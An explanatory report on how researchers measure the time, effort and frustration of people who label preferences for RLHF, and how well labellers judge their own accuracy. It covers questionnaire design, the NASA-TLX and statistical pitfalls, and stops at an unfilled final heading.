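# Measuring the effort and frustration of people who label preferences: what questionnaires and timing show about the cost of data

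## Preference queries and the burden they place on people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it for behaviour they can recognise as good but cannot define with a formula, such as a chatbot answering helpfully or a robot keeping a comfortable distance from its human co-workers. The people who give the judgements, called labellers, may be crowd workers, contractors or study volunteers. They answer preference queries, questions that ask which of two or more options is better. Anyone who proposes a new kind of query must therefore show both that a system learns well from the answers and that people can tolerate answering it.

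### From one choice to a reward model

The simplest preference query is the pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses between two options. One example is the mushroom-picking game in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), and the labeller picks the tastier of two. Suppose mushroom A is green, heavy and pleasant-smelling, while B is brown, light and stinky. If the labeller clicks A, the label records only that choice.

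A reward model turns many such clicks into a score R for any option, including options no labeller ever saw. The usual link between scores and clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats people as noisy choosers who tend to pick the higher-scoring option:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts a 73% chance of a click on A. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller clicks A and 1.31 if they click B (author's own arithmetic). Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all labels as small as possible. The AI system then trains on scores from the reward model instead of scores from labellers because, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices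 of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, no human could score every action during training.

The number of labels varies widely by task. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 and 2,000 queries for two simulated walking tasks, with a computer supplying the answers. At ten seconds each, a person would need about five and a half hours to answer the larger set (author's own arithmetic). Studies with real people usually ask for fewer labels. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gave 100 ratings per task, and those of Peng and colleagues answered 30 queries each. Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of the studies they surveyed had fewer than 20 labellers. They think products such as ChatGPT probably relied on many more, though the exact numbers are not public.

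### One pair of options, asked in different forms

A comparison is only one way to ask about the two mushrooms.

| Form of query | Question to the labeller | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better? | A |
| Comparison with a tie option | Which is better, or are they about equal? | A |
| Slider | How much better is one than the other? | Most of the way towards A |
| Rating | How good is A? (On another screen:) How good is B? | A: good. B: bad |
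| Ranking | Put A, B and a third mushroom, C, in order | A, C, B |
| Feature query | Which is better overall? Whose colour is better? Whose smell? (and so on) | A overall; A's colour; A's smell; B's weight |
| Written reason | Which is better, and what decided it? | A, because of its smell and colour |

White and colleagues note that a comparison yields a single bit. It can't show how good either option is, because adding ten points to both scores in the formula above doesn't change the predicted probability. A labeller who thinks A is better but both mushrooms are bad has no way to say so. A rating on a five-step scale can record this, and it carries up to 2.3 bits. Ranking three mushrooms means picking one of six possible orders, which carries up to 2.6 bits (author's own arithmetic for both).

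With a feature query, the labeller answers seven questions about the pair instead of one. When the labeller writes a reason instead, Peng and colleagues treat every feature it leaves out as irrelevant to the choice, swap the values of those features between the two mushrooms, and keep the label. A labeller who mentions only smell and colour leaves out four features, so one sentence gives up to 15 extra labelled pairs (author's own arithmetic). All 15 rely on the assumption that the labeller didn't care about the omitted features. If the labeller did care about weight but got tired of typing, some of the labels are wrong.

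The bit counts are also upper limits, because people answer noisily and the form of the question changes the noise. An ordering inferred from two ratings can be less accurate than a direct comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on crowd workers. In the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), workers who compared the areas of circles directly were wrong 6% of the time, while orderings inferred from numerical estimates were wrong 17% of the time. For advertising taglines, which have no correct answer, error meant disagreement between workers, and the rates were similar, at 44% for comparisons and 42% for ratings.

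A richer query may yield more information per answer but also demand more of the person answering. Researchers usually compare query types with a learning curve, which plots how good the reward model gets as the number of labels grows. Kaufmann and colleagues object that this "is not a fair comparison", because some query types are harder on the human than others. For example, a query type that needs half as many answers but takes twice as long to answer saves no time.

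Query formats that perform better can also be harder for people to use. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found comparisons with an "About Equal" button slightly but consistently easier than a slider, although the slider did significantly better on the quantitative measures. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the ten experts gave more preferences in the same time when they could compare whole groups of behaviours on one screen, but they also found this more mentally demanding than judging pairs.

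### How easy are comparisons?

Much of the literature assumes that plain comparisons demand less of people than richer queries, and that the richer queries therefore need to be justified. Peng and colleagues describe binary labels as "less burdensome" and give this as a motive for RLHF as a whole. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls comparisons "easier and faster for participants", citing a 2005 paper. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, make the opposite claim, that ratings can be cheaper and easier. They also rely on earlier work, citing White and colleagues, whose participants found ratings less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons.

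The measurements that favour comparisons are mostly about speed. Shah and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 crowd workers, who were randomly assigned to give either numerical answers or comparisons. The comparison version was quicker in all seven tasks. Workers judging people's ages from photographs took a median of 31 seconds with comparisons and 70 with numerical answers. For the taglines, the medians were 251 and 342 seconds.

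But these times are for the whole task, and the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. If each of the ten photographs appeared in one pair, workers who compared gave five answers and the others gave ten. On that assumption, comparing two ages took 6.2 seconds and estimating one took 7.0. For the taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a rating took 34 (author's own arithmetic). Comparing got people through the material faster, but it is much less clear whether it made each answer quicker.

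The time it takes to look at the options probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five raters were on average 60% faster when they compared paintings than when they rated them, and people can take in a painting at a glance. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people had to read captions first, and comparisons were not significantly faster. Both groups are tiny, so this explanation is more a guess than a finding.

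*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, reports the best direct test of strain as well as speed, using 144 crowd workers. Half of them judged attempts to land a simulated lunar lander. Choosing the better of two videos took significantly longer than giving one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and participants rated it as harder mental work, which is unsurprising since they had two videos to watch. The other half judged one-word captions for images. For them, the two types of question did not differ significantly in time or rated mental effort, though participants still found the comparison more needlessly complex.

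The burden of comparisons also depends on the alternative. Comparisons seem easier than ranking or clustering. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), users answered about 15 comparison queries a minute but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries, although they liked ranking best. The advantage can disappear when the alternative is a simple score. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Aloysius and colleagues in which people who had to decide whether, for instance, salary matters more than holidays perceived more effort than people who scored each separately. Those comparisons forced a trade-off between values, which picking the better of two chatbot answers may or may not do.

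Finally, labeling can take a long time even when each question is easy. Comparing every pair among N items takes N(N−1)/2 questions, so ten items need 45 comparisons but only ten ratings. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) used every pair and found that comparisons were efficient per question but the slowest method in total, although choosing pairs more cleverly would bring the total time closer to that of the other methods.

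It is thus fair to say that comparisons are easy when people can take in the options quickly and would otherwise have to rank them or rate them on a fine scale. The evidence doesn't support the claim in general, and few researchers check it in their own setting. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 robot studies with real participants and listed five that measured mental load.

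### What "cost" covers

When researchers call a preference query cheap or costly, they can mean the money paid for it, the time it takes, the strain on the person answering, or the labels lost.

Money is the easiest cost to see. Peng and colleagues paid their participants $16 an hour. With hourly pay, slower queries cost the employer more. If the employer instead pays a fixed fee per answer, slower queries reduce the labeller's hourly earnings without raising the employer's bill.

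Labellers may finish on time and on budget and still be exhausted or annoyed, and no invoice records that strain. It matters for their own sake, and it may also affect the data. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that tired labellers give worse answers, so a project needs more labels in total. They also say they know of no study that has measured the effect of fatigue in RLHF, so the link is plausible but unquantified.

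Studies lose labels when people give wrong answers, submit unusable responses or give no feedback at all. Peng and colleagues rejected responses that were blank or repeated one answer throughout. Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 people and kept 144 after discarding partial and duplicate submissions. In the experiment that Coroiu and colleagues ran alongside their review, four of 48 participants never gave the robot any feedback. Researchers who report time and effort only for the remaining participants leave out these losses.

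The same experiment shows that label counts alone can mislead. Participants worked beside a robot in virtual reality and judged whether it kept its distance. Those who received regular prompts gave 9.2 judgements on average, compared with 5.2 from those who spoke up only when they chose to. Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in mental load or in time per judgement. Prompting therefore seemed to produce more data without adding effort, but the volunteered judgements matched participants' own sense of safety far better.

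### Measures, study designs and a little statistics

Researchers commonly measure strain with Likert items, which are single statements that people rate on an ordered scale. In a study of 36 people, Peng and colleagues used four items, including "I was frustrated with providing labels", which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other researchers borrow from NASA-TLX, a six-question workload questionnaire. Researchers also record time on task, which is the time a labeller spends per query or in total.

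Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a known or agreed correct answer. Matters of taste often have no such answer. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language project whose authors agreed with one another on only 60% of a small set of labels. Label consistency is the share of repeated queries that a labeller answers the same way. It doesn't require a correct answer, but it is a weaker test, because someone who always clicks the left-hand option will be perfectly consistent on queries repeated in the same layout while being correct only about half the time.

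A researcher can compare two interfaces by giving each to different people or both to the same people. Coroiu and colleagues ran a between-subjects study, with 23 participants in one condition and 21 in the other. Koppol and colleagues compared four query types in a within-subjects study, where every participant used all four in varied order.

Studies of either design report their results as a few statistics. The mean is the average, and the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter around it. Pommeranz and colleagues asked 32 people how intuitive they found a method of ordering holiday features, and report a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.32. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie between 4.3 and 6.9.

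*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared two ways to judge computer-generated gestures. Participants finished each page about 6.1 seconds faster with comparisons than with ratings (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.8 seconds, p = .002). The interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods took equally long.

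In the same study, an estimated 56% of participants preferred comparisons, which does not differ significantly from an even split (p = .231). This does not show that people had no preference, because the interval runs from 46% to 66%. That range is consistent with anything from a slight majority in favour of ratings to nearly two thirds in favour of comparisons.

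## Ratings of effort and frustration

Researchers usually measure how hard labelling is by asking labellers to rate it on a scale, for example as 5 out of 7. They then treat a difference between average ratings as evidence that one interface is easier on labellers than another. To give a rating, a labeller has to remember the work, interpret the question and pick a point on the scale. The researcher then combines the ratings, usually by averaging them. Each of these steps can distort the result.

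### Remembering the work

The difficulty of labelling varies from minute to minute. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates a task's peak load, its average load and the total load accumulated over the task. A task can have a higher average load than another but a lower total. On a hypothetical load scale from 0 to 10, twenty minutes at 6 gives a total of 120, while forty minutes at 4 gives 160 (author's own arithmetic). Xie and Salvendy argue that a single rating reflects the peak, the average and the total at once, in unknown proportions.

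A questionnaire given at the end of a session measures the effort of the whole session rather than of each label, which matters when two query types take different amounts of time. White and colleagues gave each of 20 people half an hour with comparisons and half an hour with ratings, in random order. The ratings were the simplest possible kind, good or bad, for clips of one or two seconds. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so the questionnaires covered roughly 420 ratings and 260 comparisons (author's own arithmetic). Participants still found the comparisons more demanding, so the difference per label must have been even larger. If both sessions had required the same number of labels, the comparison session would have run about 60% longer, and participants might well have found it more demanding than they did.

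A researcher can avoid most of the memory problem by asking for ratings after every query. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) did this in a study of how a robot should choose its questions. One method, volume removal, looks for the pair of behaviours whose answer should rule out the most theories about what the person wants. In practice it often picks pairs that nobody can tell apart, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical options get a perfect score under this method. Their alternative, information gain, also considers how confidently a person could answer.

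The researchers tested the two methods on 15 people in two simulations and on 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced which question. After each question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. A questionnaire at the end of the session couldn't have compared the methods, because participants couldn't have said which method's questions had tired them.

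People take two to three seconds to answer a Likert item, according to *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), which is negligible if each query involves reading two long chatbot answers. But White and colleagues' participants needed only about 4.3 seconds per rating, so an item after each one would have lengthened the session by half or more (my calculation), and the interruptions might have annoyed people more than the labelling did. Asking after every tenth query would be a reasonable compromise.

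### Interpreting the question

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Schrum and colleagues cite an example in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed when the researchers reworded it negatively. If both versions went to people with the same opinions, at least one person in five would have agreed with both (author's own arithmetic). A labeller with this habit will seem relaxed if the item is "It was easy to choose" and frustrated if it is "I was frustrated with providing labels", the wording that Peng and colleagues used.

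The habit does less damage to a comparison between two interfaces, because it shifts both ratings in the same direction and largely cancels out. Politeness towards the researcher is a bigger problem, because participants who can guess which interface the researcher invented may rate it more kindly, and that bias doesn't cancel out. Bıyık and colleagues guarded against this by hiding which method had produced each question. When two interfaces look different, participants will always know which one they are using, so researchers can only avoid hinting at which is new.

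A common defence against acquiescence is to mix positive and negative statements and reverse the scores of the negative ones. Schrum and colleagues decline to recommend for or against this. Disagreeing with "I was frustrated" is not quite the same as agreeing with "I enjoyed this", and reversed items can confuse people, so the researcher may be unsure what the total measures.

White and colleagues asked questions instead of offering statements, which removes the temptation to agree. Their questions, adapted from the NASA-TLX, included "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" and "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" The second question combines five feelings in one rating. A labeller who worries about doing the job badly and one who is very bored could both give the same high score, though the first needs better instructions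 and the second probably needs a shorter session.

### Hard work and unpleasant work

Difficulty depends mostly on the task, effort is what the person puts in, and frustration is how the work feels to them. The three often go together, but people can find a hard query satisfying or an easy one tedious.

White and colleagues' participants found comparisons harder than ratings and felt they had done the task less successfully with comparisons, yet they split evenly on which they liked more. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. Liking and effort therefore seem to be separate, and a researcher who cares about whether labellers come back tomorrow should ask about both. White and colleagues instead conclude that the question about liking is less informative than the others because liking is so subjective. This seems a less natural conclusion, since frustration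 is also subjective.

Difficulty can also differ from effort. Choosing between two identical robot movements is difficult because there is no basis for a choice, but it may take no effort, since the labeller can click either one and move on. The item that Bıyık and colleagues used measures the difficulty but could easily miss the lack of effort. They also asked a yes/no question, "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?", which is arguably more useful. In both simulations, people answered "no" significantly more often about the volume-removal questions, which explains why those questions were hard.

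Even very low demands produce workload scores above zero. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups in the literature who did nothing but wait, and their NASA-TLX scores were 12.0 and 14.8 out of 100. Waiting can be irritating, and so can labeling hundreds of easy comparisons.

### The NASA-TLX, step by step

Hart and Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index in the 1980s for studies of pilots in automated aircraft. People answer its six questions on lines running from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The table gives the questions, slightly shortened, with invented answers from two labellers, Ana and Ben.

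| Question | Ana's rating | Ana's weight | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand: How much mental and perceptual activity was required? | 70 | 5 | 20 |
| Physical demand: How much physical activity was required? | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Temporal demand: How much time pressure did you feel? | 40 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance: How successful do you think you were? (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 30 | 3 | 30 |
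| Effort: How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance? | 60 | 4 | 30 |
| Frustration: How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed did you feel? | 50 | 1 | 90 |

The unweighted score, known as the Raw TLX, is the plain average of the six ratings. For Ana it is 260/6, or 43. The original procedure adds a step in which the person goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six headings and picks the one that mattered more to the task. Each heading's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. Ana's weighted score is

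(5×70 + 0×10 + 2×40 + 3×30 + 4×60 + 1×50) / 15 = 54

The same answers give a score of 43 or 54 depending on the version (author's arithmetic). Babaei and colleagues cite work by Nygren showing that the weights add little, and researchers now generally recommend the raw score. Anyone comparing scores between studies needs to know which version each study used.

Ben's raw score is also 43, but Ana worked hard and was moderately frustrated, while Ben put in little effort and was extremely frustrated. A researcher who reports only the overall score would conclude that the two had the same experience.

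The performance question is easy to misread because it runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. A successful labeller should therefore mark a *low* number. If Ana overlooked this and marked 70 instead of 30, her raw score would rise by almost 7 points, which is larger than many of the differences researchers hope to find. The physical question causes a milder problem for labelling studies. Clicking a mouse takes about equally little effort on every interface, so one sixth of the score hardly changes. If a new interface raised mental demand by 12 points and changed nothing else, the raw score would rise by just 2 (author's own arithmetic).

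### Should researchers keep using it?

Babaei and colleagues make the most thorough recent case against the NASA-TLX questionnaire. They found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and all but two used the NASA-TLX. They then closely read a random sample of 75. These papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire was measuring, including workload, cognitive load and difficulty. Only 14 stated that they used the raw score and two that they used the weighted one, while most of the rest left it unclear. Fourteen changed the scale, for instance to seven points, and 20 compared individual questions without computing an overall score. Babaei and colleagues stress that the sample is too small for precise percentages, but it clearly shows that the questionnaire is often used sloppily.

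Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the raw TLX questionnaire could detect a difference in difficulty. Online participants typed sentences using only the space bar, which they pressed when a moving light reached the right group of letters. The light moved every second for half the participants and every half second for the others. Participants needed 11.81 steps of the light per character with the fast version and 5.64 with the slow one. Babaei and colleagues take this as proof that the fast version was harder. Yet among the 98 people whose data they analysed, the average raw TLX score was 48 for the fast version and 52 for the slow one (p = .19). A rival 17-question instrument, the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, showed no significant difference either. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.23, although both are supposed to measure workload.

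It is quite possible that participants gave the two versions similar scores because the versions were similarly taxing, despite the difference in step counts. Each step of the fast version lasted half as long. Multiplying steps by duration gives about 5.6 seconds per character for the slow version and 5.9 for the fast one (author's own arithmetic), so the two groups typed at almost the same speed. People with the fast version may have used more steps because they let the light go round again when they missed a letter. Earlier work did find more typing errors at such short intervals, so the fast version may still have been somewhat harder.

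Dropouts may also have made the ratings less reliable, since only 100 of the 188 people who started finished. If those who struggled most with the fast version gave up, its ratings would have come from the people who coped. Each participant also tried only one version and, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge, had nothing to compare it to.

The experiment also produced some evidence in the questionnaire's favour. Participants did the typing task twice, once after an easy memory exercise and once after a hard one. Their average scores for the typing were nearly the same, at 49.9 and 50.6, so the strain of the earlier exercise didn't seem to affect the ratings. Babaei and colleagues rightly point out that an insensitive questionnaire would pass this test too.

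There are practical reasons to keep using the NASA-TLX in labelling studies. It is short, covers both effort and frustration, and has many published results to compare with. Hertzum's review of 556 papers found an average score of 42. The obvious alternative did no better in the same experiment, and questions that researchers write themselves have usually not been tested. Babaei and colleagues say that one study cannot invalidate a scale, but their criticism does mean that a researcher shouldn't treat "no significant difference in TLX" as proof that two interfaces are equally demanding. It is also a good reason to keep the wording unchanged, state which version was used and publish the six ratings next to the overall score.

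### One question or several

Any single answer contains some random error. A labeller may misread the item, hesitate between 4 and 5, or still be cross about the last query. Averaging the answers to several questions about the same thing partly cancels these errors. If the errors are independent, the average of four answers has half the random error of one. Schrum and colleagues therefore recommend at least four items for anything complex. They use "Likert scale" only for such a set of related items, whose scores a researcher adds up, and not for a single item with five or seven options.

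Several items also let the researcher check how well they hang together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By convention, an alpha of 0.7 or more is acceptable. Babaei and colleagues found an alpha of 0.74 for the six TLX questions, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.32. Four questions with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only about 0.65 (author's arithmetic). Alpha depends on correlations between questions, so a researcher who asks only one question can't calculate it, and can't tell from one round of answers whether that question is excellent or mostly noise.

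Alpha can mislead too, because it rises with the number of items even if they measure different things. As the example of Ana and Ben shows, if effort and frustration are separate, an acceptable alpha doesn't make their average meaningful.

The research that Schrum and colleagues review suggests that a single questionnaire item is enough to measure something simple and concrete. "It was easy to choose" seems to meet that condition, because it was asked about a pair of movements that the person had just watched. Bıyık and colleagues also collected 15 answers per person for each method, so much of the random error would average out. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent misunderstanding, though, such as a participant taking "easy" to mean "quick" all 15 times.

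### When averages and t-tests mislead

The points on a rating scale are ordered categories. A 5 means more frustration than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that the relation between workload and ratings is S-shaped, with unequal steps along the scale. A TLX score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

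Most researchers average the ratings and compare the averages with a t-test, which measures the gap between two means relative to the scatter of the answers. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that every psychology article they examined that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as measurements like length or weight. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups.

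A reversal is easy to construct. Suppose 100 people use interface A, another 100 use interface B, and everyone rates their frustration from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

| Answer | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 1.52 | 1.78 |

A t-test gives p = .04, so a researcher would normally report that B is more frustrating. But these counts come from a model in which the typical user is *less* frustrated with B. In the model, each person has a hidden level of frustration that can take any value, and fixed boundaries at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 divide it into the five answers. If the hidden levels follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

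P(answer is k or lower) = Φ((boundary above k − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The counts for A come from μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, and those for B from μ = 1.0 and σ = 2.0 (author's own arithmetic throughout the example). People disagree much more about B. Those who found it wonderful can't go below 1, while those who hated it can go all the way up to 5, and so the average rises.

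Ordinal regression uses the counts to estimate the model's boundaries, the hidden means and, if the researcher allows for it, a different spread in each group. In this example it would recover a higher mean for A. In one example from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke use a version called ordered probit to compare the ratings of two films. The ordinary analysis and the ordered-probit analysis show strong differences in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model fits the actual ratings much better. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models with free software.

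Rank tests, such as the Mann–Whitney test, are simpler and use only the order of the answers. In the example, if every A user is paired with every B user, the B user gave the higher rating in 31% of pairs and the A user in 30%, with ties in the rest. A rank test would find essentially no difference. It avoids the false conclusion but misses that 11 people in 100 were clearly frustrated with B and nobody was with A. If a project loses labellers because a few get fed up and leave, those 11 matter more than any average. Printing the counts is easy and would have shown this.

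*Ordinal Models* says that t-tests overestimate how much information is in the answers, while rank tests underestimate it. *Appraisal of Statistical Practices in HRI* (2016) says that human–robot interaction researchers who switch to rank tests to reduce false positives lose some ability to detect real differences.

Jones (2021) sides with researchers who have found serious errors in using the t-test on rating-scale answers, but also summarises the usual defence, that treating the answers as measurements does little harm once there are five or more options. Schrum and colleagues review simulations suggesting that analyses based on means do reasonably well with single items when the answers are spread symmetrically, and badly when they pile up at one end. One of these studies found that the t-test gave too many false positives for samples of 5 to 15 people, the size of many labelling studies.

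Schrum and colleagues object less to totals over several items, which behave more like measurements. This may be too lenient for frustration. If most labellers answer "strongly disagree" to one statement about frustration, they will probably do the same for the other three, and the totals will cluster at the bottom of the scale as the single-item ratings did. Adding items reduces random error but doesn't prevent this clustering.

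In labelling studies, a t-test on ratings is defensible when the answers cluster around the middle of the scale and vary about equally for both interfaces. Effort ratings often meet these conditions, but frustration ratings from a pleasant half-hour study with paid volunteers probably won't. White and colleagues sensibly displayed medians and quartiles, which rely only on the order of the answers. Bıyık and colleagues used a two-sample t-test on their seven-point item. That test also assumes that the two sets of ratings came from unrelated people, but the same participants rated both methods. Their conclusion probably still holds, since the difference was significant at p < .005 in every setting and the answers to the yes/no question support it.

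### How common are these mistakes?

Schrum and colleagues checked 110 papers with Likert-type questionnaires from the 2016–2019 meetings of the main conference on human–robot interaction, a field that overlaps heavily with research on preference queries. Only three of the papers applied proper tests to properly designed scales.

That figure is low partly because the standard is demanding and a paper could fail it in many ways. More than half of the papers did not report checking the assumptions of their tests, such as whether the data followed a bell curve, though some researchers may have checked without mentioning it. About 37% had a problem with the design of the scale, such as too few items or no reported alpha, and about 21% ran t-tests or similar tests on single items without checking whether the answers clustered at one end. The papers also called a single item a "Likert scale" in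 29% of cases, which is imprecise but doesn't affect the results.

A rarer error may be the most consequential. About 11% of the papers tested several related items separately without correcting for the number of tests. If the six TLX questions were independent and each was tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26% (this report's calculation). When Schrum and colleagues applied a standard correction to these papers, about 40% of the reported results were no longer significant. The correction is strict, and they say their review doesn't refute any paper's conclusions. They also admit making such mistakes in their own earlier work.

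Part of the problem is that researchers keep writing new questionnaire items instead of reusing tested ones. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) offers a searchable collection of existing questionnaires and a guideline for judging their quality, which should make it easier to find a suitable one.

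## Asking labellers how accurately they communicated

The quickest way to find out whether a new preference query lets people express themselves is to ask them. Peng and colleagues included such a question in their mushroom study, and the usual wording begins "I could accurately communicate". The answers have the same weaknesses as ratings of effort. They are also limited because labellers who rate their own accuracy are making a claim partly about a computer program whose workings they can't see, whereas they know better than anyone whether they are frustrated.

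### Three judgements in one answer

Suppose a labeller has compared 30 pairs of mushrooms and now rates the statement "I could accurately communicate my preferences". To answer properly, they have to know what they prefer, judge whether the query format let them express it, and guess what the reward model inferred from their clicks.

Labellers will find it hard to guess what the reward model learned from their choices. Suppose a labeller cares only about smell, and in almost every pair the better-smelling mushroom was also the heavier one. The labeller chose honestly and may well rate their communication 7 out of 7. But the same choices fit a preference for heavy mushrooms equally well, so the reward model may recommend heavy mushrooms that stink. Whether this happens depends on which pairs the labeller saw and how the training works, neither of which the labeller can learn by introspection.

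Separate questions would be clearer. A researcher could ask labellers how much they agree with "I knew which option I preferred" and "The questions let me say what I preferred", and ask about the learner only after labellers have seen some of its output.

### Knowing one's own preference

People can be unreliable even about what they prefer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels reflect no preference at all, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. Converse (1964) found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave very different answers, which suggests that many had no settled opinion. In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, and it depends on what the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one output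 is clearly better. They worry more about questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

A labeller with no real preference may still report communicating one accurately, because clicking an answer felt easy. An "I don't know" button would help. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding one greatly changed the distribution of answers.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether labellers keep track of their own choices. Fifty online participants read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and justified the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants caught only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One participant rejected a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised the same answer as specific and accurate.

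These results don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some may also have noticed the swap without objecting, as 40% showed some sign of awareness. Still, people who defend a choice they never made are unlikely to remember accurately how well 30 choices expressed their wishes.

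Wu's experiment doesn't show whether confident labellers are right more often than hesitant ones. To test that, a researcher would have to record labellers' confidence in each label and compare it with the label's accuracy. There is little direct evidence on this for preference labelling, and the best substitute comes from experiments on conversation.

### Feeling understood

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud so that a listener would understand one particular meaning. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes 40 pairs of people who used sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where the listener had to work out who had the gun.

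According to *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay that summarises the experiment, speakers thought the listener had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. When the listener got the wrong meaning, speakers still believed they had succeeded 46% of the time. A speaker who felt understood was therefore right about three times in four (own calculation). Schonwlad instead reports the 46% as the failure rate when speakers felt understood, which doesn't fit the other figures.

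A second group knew the intended meanings and overheard the speakers. They expected success in 56% of cases, so they did not overestimate it. Knowing the right answer therefore can't fully explain the speakers' optimism. Keysar suspects that the mental effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to notice how ambiguous their words are.

The gap was larger in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), which had 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sit back to back. In each pair, a speaker said an ambiguous phrase and a listener chose among four possible meanings. Speakers thought listeners had chosen correctly 70% of the time. The actual figure was 44%, and guessing would have given 25%. Speakers' confidence was also a poor guide to which phrases had failed. Its correlation with listeners' success averaged 0.23, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match.

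The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. Speakers expected these listeners to be right 50% of the time, and they were right 35% of the time. Speakers correctly predicted that a shared language would help, but they expected it to add 20 percentage points when it added 9 (author's own arithmetic). If labellers are similar, comparing self-reported accuracy between two interfaces could correctly show which one helps them communicate more accurately, but greatly exaggerate the difference.

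The percentages won't carry over to labelling, because the researchers chose phrases that were easy to misunderstand. But the situation is similar, since labellers usually get no reply and the researchers say their results apply most directly to one-way communication. A click also doesn't convey the reason for the choice, though that reason probably feels obvious to the labeller.

Familiarity may make the problem worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian listeners overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a variety of Chinese, apparently because Spanish made them more confident. An interface that feels like ordinary conversation might likewise raise labellers' self-reported accuracy more than their real accuracy, but this is conjecture, since the study tested listeners rather than labellers.

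Researchers could easily adapt the method to reward models. After labelling, each person would choose between the options in ten new pairs and predict whether the reward model would agree with each choice. The gap between predicted and actual agreement would measure the overestimation directly.

### Giving people a preference to express

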